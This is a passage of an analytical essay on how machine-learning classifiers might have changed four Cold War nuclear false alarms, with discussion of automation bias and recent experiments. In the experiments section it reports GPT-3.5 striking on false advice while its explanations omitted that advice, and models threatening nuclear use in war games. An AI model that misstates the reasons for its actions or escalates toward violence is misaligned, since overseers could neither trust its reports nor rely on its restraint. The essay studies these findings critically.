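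Space Systems Command's *The Guardian’s Edge* suggests that AI could tell warning crews what type of missile they are tracking, but doesn't claim that such a tool exists. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the military is increasingly using AI in systems meant to predict a nuclear launch before it happens. If so, these systems would have even fewer useful examples to learn from than systems that detect an attack, because a test launch produces a real plume, but preparations for a test may look little like preparations for war.

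Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Space Force requested $6.4 billion in fiscal year 2027 for research and development on its three main missile-warning and tracking satellite programmes. The figure does not show how much, if any, would pay for machine learning.

Official US policy limits AI's role in nuclear decisions but does not prevent a classifier from influencing what warning information people see. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions, but that a person would remain "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. His successor says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that AI will not replace people in key decisions. A law passed in December 2024 states that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action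 in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

### Russia and China

Much less is public about Russia and China. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, thought it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described nuclear command and communications as one of the two most likely areas for AI in the near to medium term. Both are forecasts, and neither shows that Russia or China has put a learned classifier into service.

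The Pakistani newspaper The News wrote in its report on the SIPRI Yearbook for 2026 that AI in nuclear command systems is believed to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. "Monitoring" is a vague term that could include some warning work.

Russia and China could both use machine learning in their warning systems. Russia's newer satellites have to pick out missile plumes against sunlit cloud, and a learned classifier would be an obvious choice for that task. China is building its own warning network, and President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping. Neither government has published anything comparable to the American figures on false tracks, so outsiders cannot tell whether their warning crews already rely on such software.

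## How the four alarms might have gone with machine learning

A machine-learning program could have made each of the four alarms easier or harder to recognise as false, depending on where it was used in the warning system and what it had been trained on. Hindsight makes this difficult to judge fairly, because anyone who knows that sunlight caused the 1983 alarm can imagine a program trained on exactly that kind of sunlight.

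A fair account of how each alarm might have gone with machine learning has to specify in advance which data the program receives, which examples engineers could have collected by that date, and what the officer sees on the screen. It can assume modern software but no data from later years, and it must leave the fault, the officers and their instructions unchanged. Each alarm still has a favourable and an unfavourable version, because the designers would have had to choose among several sensible designs without knowing which fault would occur.

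### November 1979: an attack built to look real

Suppose NORAD had put the program at the end of the 427M system, where it read the finished picture of an attack and gave the duty officers a probability that the attack was real. Engineers would have had to train it on simulated attacks, and NORAD's own test scenarios were the most convenient ones. On 9 November the program would then have received an input very like its training examples and given the attack a probability close to 1. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would not have helped, because NORAD's simulated attack would have matched the training data more closely than a real Soviet attack could have.

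The labels would have been another weakness. A program trained to choose between "attack" and "no attack" could not report that a test had entered the live system unless engineers had given it examples of that happening. The officers had no such examples either, but they could still suspect that the computers were wrong.

In the favourable version, the program would have read the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles, because the test data entered the system further along. The officers had the same evidence on their own displays and began to doubt the attack within a minute, so the program would have saved them little time. A program that compared the sensor data with NORAD's display and reported the mismatch would have been more useful.

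The comparison would have been much weaker if designers had given the program only the detections and not the equipment's status. Suppose working satellites would detect a mass attack 99 times in 100, and that they are out of order 5 per cent of the time. If the status shows that the satellites are working, a blank display is about 100 times as likely without an attack as with one. Without the status, it is only about 17 times as likely, because a breakdown could also explain a blank display during an attack. The memorandum that Odom forwarded gave Carter both the detections and the status.

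### June 1980: a fault after the analysis

The failing chip was in the multiplexer, which wrote messages after NORAD's computers had finished analysing the sensor data. A better classifier for satellite or radar signals would have correctly reported no missiles, but the multiplexer would still have changed the zeros to 2s.

Machine learning might even have made things worse. If SAC's officers had heard that the new program almost never raised a false alarm, they would have had more reason to believe a warning of 2,020 missiles that appeared to come from it. The program's record would have been accurate, but it would not have covered faults in the circuit between the program and the screen.

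The check on outgoing messages that NORAD added afterwards could have caught the error without machine learning. A machine-learning program that monitored only the outgoing line would have been a poor substitute. The line had constantly carried zeros, so a program trained on that traffic would have flagged any other number as unusual, including the numbers in a real attack.

Machine learning could have done more at the posts that received the warnings. A program trained on simulated attacks would probably have given a low score to a sequence in which two submarine-launched missiles became 200, vanished, and were replaced by 2,020 missiles of another type. The officers noticed that the sequence was implausible, but a program could have flagged it within seconds at every post.

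In the unfavourable version, SAC has a program that summarises the warning in words. It might have turned those disjointed numbers into "a large combined attack by submarine and land-based missiles". That summary would have been more coherent than the data justified, and it would have left out the oddities that made the officers suspicious.

### September 1983: sunlight missing from the data

Oko's computer already classified its signals automatically. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) contrasts rules-based systems, whose decisions are consistent and repeatable, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to understand and may not be repeatable. The Soviet alarm suggests that this difference matters less than one might hope. Petrov described a long series of fixed checks, which the false target passed. Rules applied consistently can still misclassify a signal, and a trained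 classifier with fixed weights would also normally give the same answer to the same signal.

By September 1983, Oko had been on full duty for about a year. Suppose sunlight fell on the sensors in this confusing way once every five years on average. The chance that a year of recordings contained no example would be 82 per cent, and with 15 years of recordings it would be 5 per cent. A classifier trained in Moscow that summer would therefore very likely have had no similar example to learn from. It would have compared the bright spots with missile plumes, aircraft and ordinary cloud, and could easily have given them a high score.

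With more background data or a second viewing angle, the classifier would have done much better. Forden and colleagues report that the Russians had both by 2000, but a fair replay can't include either. The same data and the extra satellite also helped Soviet engineers improve their existing program, so if a replay did include them, much of the benefit would come from better observation and only part from machine learning.

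Machine learning might have helped Petrov even without later data or technology. Engineers could have given the program the positions of the Sun and the satellite, and made it withhold a rating when it had few examples of that combination. Petrov would then have read on his panel that the system had little data on these conditions. Instead, he had to rely on his own knowledge of the software to doubt the report, while the computer was giving it the "highest" rating.

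A modern designer would be tempted to replace the operators who watched the telescope images with an image classifier, perhaps trained on the same labelled launches as the infrared program. If both programs then mistook sunlight for a missile plume, Petrov would have had two reports of an attack and no crew member who disagreed.

A higher-level program that scored whole attacks could have used the number of missiles as evidence, as Petrov did. If engineers had trained it on massive first strikes, it would have given five missiles a low score. But it would have given 500 false missiles a high score, and it would also have scored five missiles highly if the training scenarios had included small strikes on the Soviet leadership.

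### January 1995: a real rocket

A classifier would probably have correctly identified the Norwegian rocket as a large rocket with several stages, but that would not have shown whether anyone was attacking Russia.

A program trained on an ordinary set of examples could have misjudged the rocket. The Russian crews had observed many launches from Andøya, all of smaller rockets, and Russia presumably had data on American submarine missiles. If the program had to choose between the labels "research rocket" and "submarine missile", it could well have chosen the second because of the rocket's size. The rocket's steep climb would have been unusual for either label. The climb matched only one kind of attack, a nuclear explosion high above the radars, and because that had never happened, the program would have had only simulations of it.

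In the favourable version, the program would have compared each new track with a list of announced launches. Norway's letter gave the launcher's position and the areas where the stages would fall, and a language program could have extracted these details. A match on time alone would have been weak evidence, because the announced hours covered 189 of the 648 hours in the 27 days, and a launch at a random moment would have fallen within them 29 per cent of the time. A match on both position and course would have been far more convincing.

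None of this would have helped if the letter had never left the foreign ministry. Somebody would first have had to connect the diplomats' mail to the radar crews' computers, and an official who saw the need for that could have telephoned the crews instead. Even a perfect match would have left the question of intent partly open, because radar data contains no direct evidence of intent and more training examples would not add any.

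### What one score would hide

In both American alarms, officers recognised the error largely because their sources disagreed. A program that merges the sources into a single score, for example by rating each from 0 to 1 and taking the average, can hide that disagreement.

| Situation | Satellites | Radars | NORAD's message | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint signs of a missile in every source | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
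| A faulty circuit sends a false message | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sunlight fools the satellites, and NORAD rejects the report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

An officer with all the figures would call NORAD about the faulty circuit and ask the satellite crew about the sunlight. He might well worry most about the faint signs, because three sources partly agree. If he had only the combined score, he would have no reason to treat the situations differently.

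A good designer would not use a plain average. A program could learn that a missile message without supporting evidence usually means broken equipment, but it would need examples of such faults. At the rate NORAD estimated for Hart and Goldwater, a decade of careful records would have produced only 20 or 30 examples, most of them probably unlike the next fault.

Merging reports can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a satellite report favours an attack by 100 to 1, and NORAD's computers repeat it in another message. A program that treats the two as independent multiplies the ratios and gets 10,000 to 1. The evidence is still worth only 100 to 1, because the message would repeat any mistake in the satellite report. An officer who knows how the system is wired can allow for this, but not if the program shows him only the result.

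*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* applies this worry to the June events. The officers gave considerable weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see that no sensor had detected an attack. The article argues that if a sophisticated AI had produced the display as an assessment, a call to NORAD might not have resolved the question, because NORAD's staff might not have known how the program reached its assessment. This is a fair extension of what happened, since NORAD's staff in 1980 could at least say with confidence what the sensors showed.

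Designers can avoid much of this by showing the separate sources next to the score, but officers might not keep looking at them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people make more errors from automation bias when the automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer whose merged score had been right for years might stop checking the sensors and so miss a rare fault.

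### Where people were slow

In June 1980, officers quickly saw that the data was false but took a long time to act on that conclusion. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, NORAD gave an "all clear" about three minutes into the 3 June alarm, assessed the data as false 12 minutes later, and issued a formal "no" only after 29 minutes. By then the NMCC had called a threat assessment conference and an aircraft had taken off. On 6 June, SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after that day's conference ended.

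The article finds no good reason for these delays, and suggests that the officers' checklists had no option for distrusting a display they couldn't explain. It also argues that neither display conference should have been held. That seems too harsh, since these calls were meant for checking puzzling data and had very little downside, though the threat assessment conference is much harder to defend.

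A log of NORAD's assessments, visible at every post, would probably have made that conference unnecessary. A program without machine learning could have kept the log and prompted the officers to end the alert, but it would not have changed SAC's instruction to alert the crews on any indication of attack. The article attributes much of what happened to the assumption behind such instructions, that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. Engineers building a new program for SAC would have started from the same assumption and might well have set its threshold for an alert low.

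An enemy could also exploit a program that dismissed alarms by itself. Hart and Goldwater worried about a real attack that follows stray data, and the same article compares this to what people would now call a cyberattack. If NORAD had trained a program after June 1980 to dismiss random 2s, an enemy who learned of this could have sent some 2s before launching missiles.

Messmer hopes that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. In the four alarms, the gain would probably have been uneven. In 1979 and 1980, officers needed between two and six minutes to recognise the error, so faster software could have saved at most a few minutes. In 1995 a program might have worked out the rocket's course more quickly than the crews, but it would still have had to wait for the motors to burn out. In 1983 the decisive evidence would have come from radar, which could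 not have detected any warheads until they rose above the horizon, whatever software was used.

Human oversight does not guarantee a good result either. Messmer notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were supervising them. Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* as the opposite case, in which people overruled a computer that was right.

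### Experiments with people and language models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have replayed any of the four alarms with AI models or human subjects. The closest is an undergraduate thesis whose design resembles Petrov's situation. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, an undated summary of the thesis, describes an experiment in which 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first.

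Some participants also received a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI trained on military data, but Tao had written or altered the assessment. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a strike.

| Group | Chose to strike in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
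| AI that had failed badly in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

Seeing one serious failure seems to have removed the effect. This fits Petrov, who knew that Oko had gone into service with flaws. It fits SAC less well, because its officers had seen the display fail on 3 June and still sent the crews out on 6 June. They were following an instruction that applied whether or not they trusted the display.

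The study had only 113 participants. The percentages fit 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44 choosing to strike, so the main result depends on about eight additional people. Most participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the result may partly reflect ordinary deference to advice. The participants were also deciding whether to start a war, a decision no duty officer in the four alarms could make.

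Tao ran the same test on two large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, ten times per model in each condition. Without advice, neither model struck in the last crisis. With advice from the reliable "AI", GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its explanation left out the advice and said that the indicators themselves looked dangerous. Both models are old, but the result shows why a second AI may be a poor check on the first if it can read the first's output. Tao recommends running such systems separately and training them on different data, so that officers do not mistake a copied error for independent agreement.

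Kahn and colleagues tested future officers on identifying aircraft rather than missiles. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had a few seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst" that was wrong about half the time. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

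In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the computer's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets also gave more attention to how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. These results are encouraging. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference, though their comparison cannot prove it.

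They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include many trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice. Cadets who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting the advice.

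Recent tests of language models concern advice to leaders, which comes after warning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 invented scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. It asked each model every version of each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of responses, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

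Three of the eight models made nuclear choices significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences said that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. A false alarm would convey much the same message. Nuclear choices also varied with the country being advised, averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and real experts might also disagree with one another or change their minds. Still, an officer who asked such a model twice about the same alarm could get two different recommendations.

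*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that three models playing national leaders in a war game threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. The models were bargaining with an opponent, so their behaviour is little evidence of how well a program would recognise a false alarm.

### An AI in Petrov's place

Many writers conclude from the Soviet alarm that an AI would have started a war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a false alarm could have triggered nuclear war if an AI had been "in control" that night. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes a similar case and extends it to the Cuban missile crisis and a NATO exercise in November 1983.

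Petrov's job was to judge a report from the satellites and tell his superiors what he thought. He did not control any missiles, so the claim compares him with a machine that has far more power than he had.

Oko's computer already did much the same job as an AI classifier for satellite signals would. It reported five launches with high confidence and probably sent the alarm up the chain of command by itself, but the Soviet Union launched no missiles in response. A learned classifier might have made the same mistake or avoided it, but it would have had no more authority to launch than Oko's computer did.

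An AI doing Petrov's job could have done little except confirm the attack if it had only the computer's own rating. Given the number of missiles, the telescope operators' report and Oko's record of faults as well, it might have reached his conclusion. It would also have avoided his 50-50 estimate if it had taken account of how rarely countries start nuclear wars. But somebody would have had to enter the chance of an American attack, and in the autumn of 1983 that figure might have come from Soviet intelligence officers who were looking for signs of one.

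If the program had wrongly confirmed the attack, the alarm would have gone to people who could still reject it. Podvig told Business Insider that the worst result would have been a preliminary command, which would have readied the nuclear forces to launch without authorizing them to do so. That command would have been more dangerous if Blair was right about Soviet strategy.

Only an AI with the leader's authority could have started a war by itself. Brookings argues that a system trained on the doctrine of the time might have fired, because that doctrine probably required immediate retaliation. Podvig disagrees about the doctrine and says the Soviet procedure was to wait. A program trained on that procedure would have waited too. Brookings also accepts that a very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would.

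No government is known to plan a system that would let AI launch nuclear weapons on its own. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this in late 2024. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on public reactions to nuclear threats, illustrates real launch authority with an imaginary scenario in which Russia announces that its AI will fire automatically if its sensors detect a NATO missile launch. Connecting a classifier to the missiles in this way would be a political decision, and it would be dangerous even if the classifier were excellent.

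Petrov's story supports a narrower warning about people trusting the system too much. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) treats him as an officer who resisted automation bias. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) points out that another officer who simply trusted the warning system could have caused a very different outcome. A human officer could have made that mistake with the computer Oko already had, without any machine learning.

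The claim about AI is closest to true when a leader has formal authority but no practical way to question the warning. A president with three minutes, a single score and advisers who cannot explain it might approve whatever response the score seems to require. The classifier would then have largely made the decision, even though nobody had given it the power to launch.
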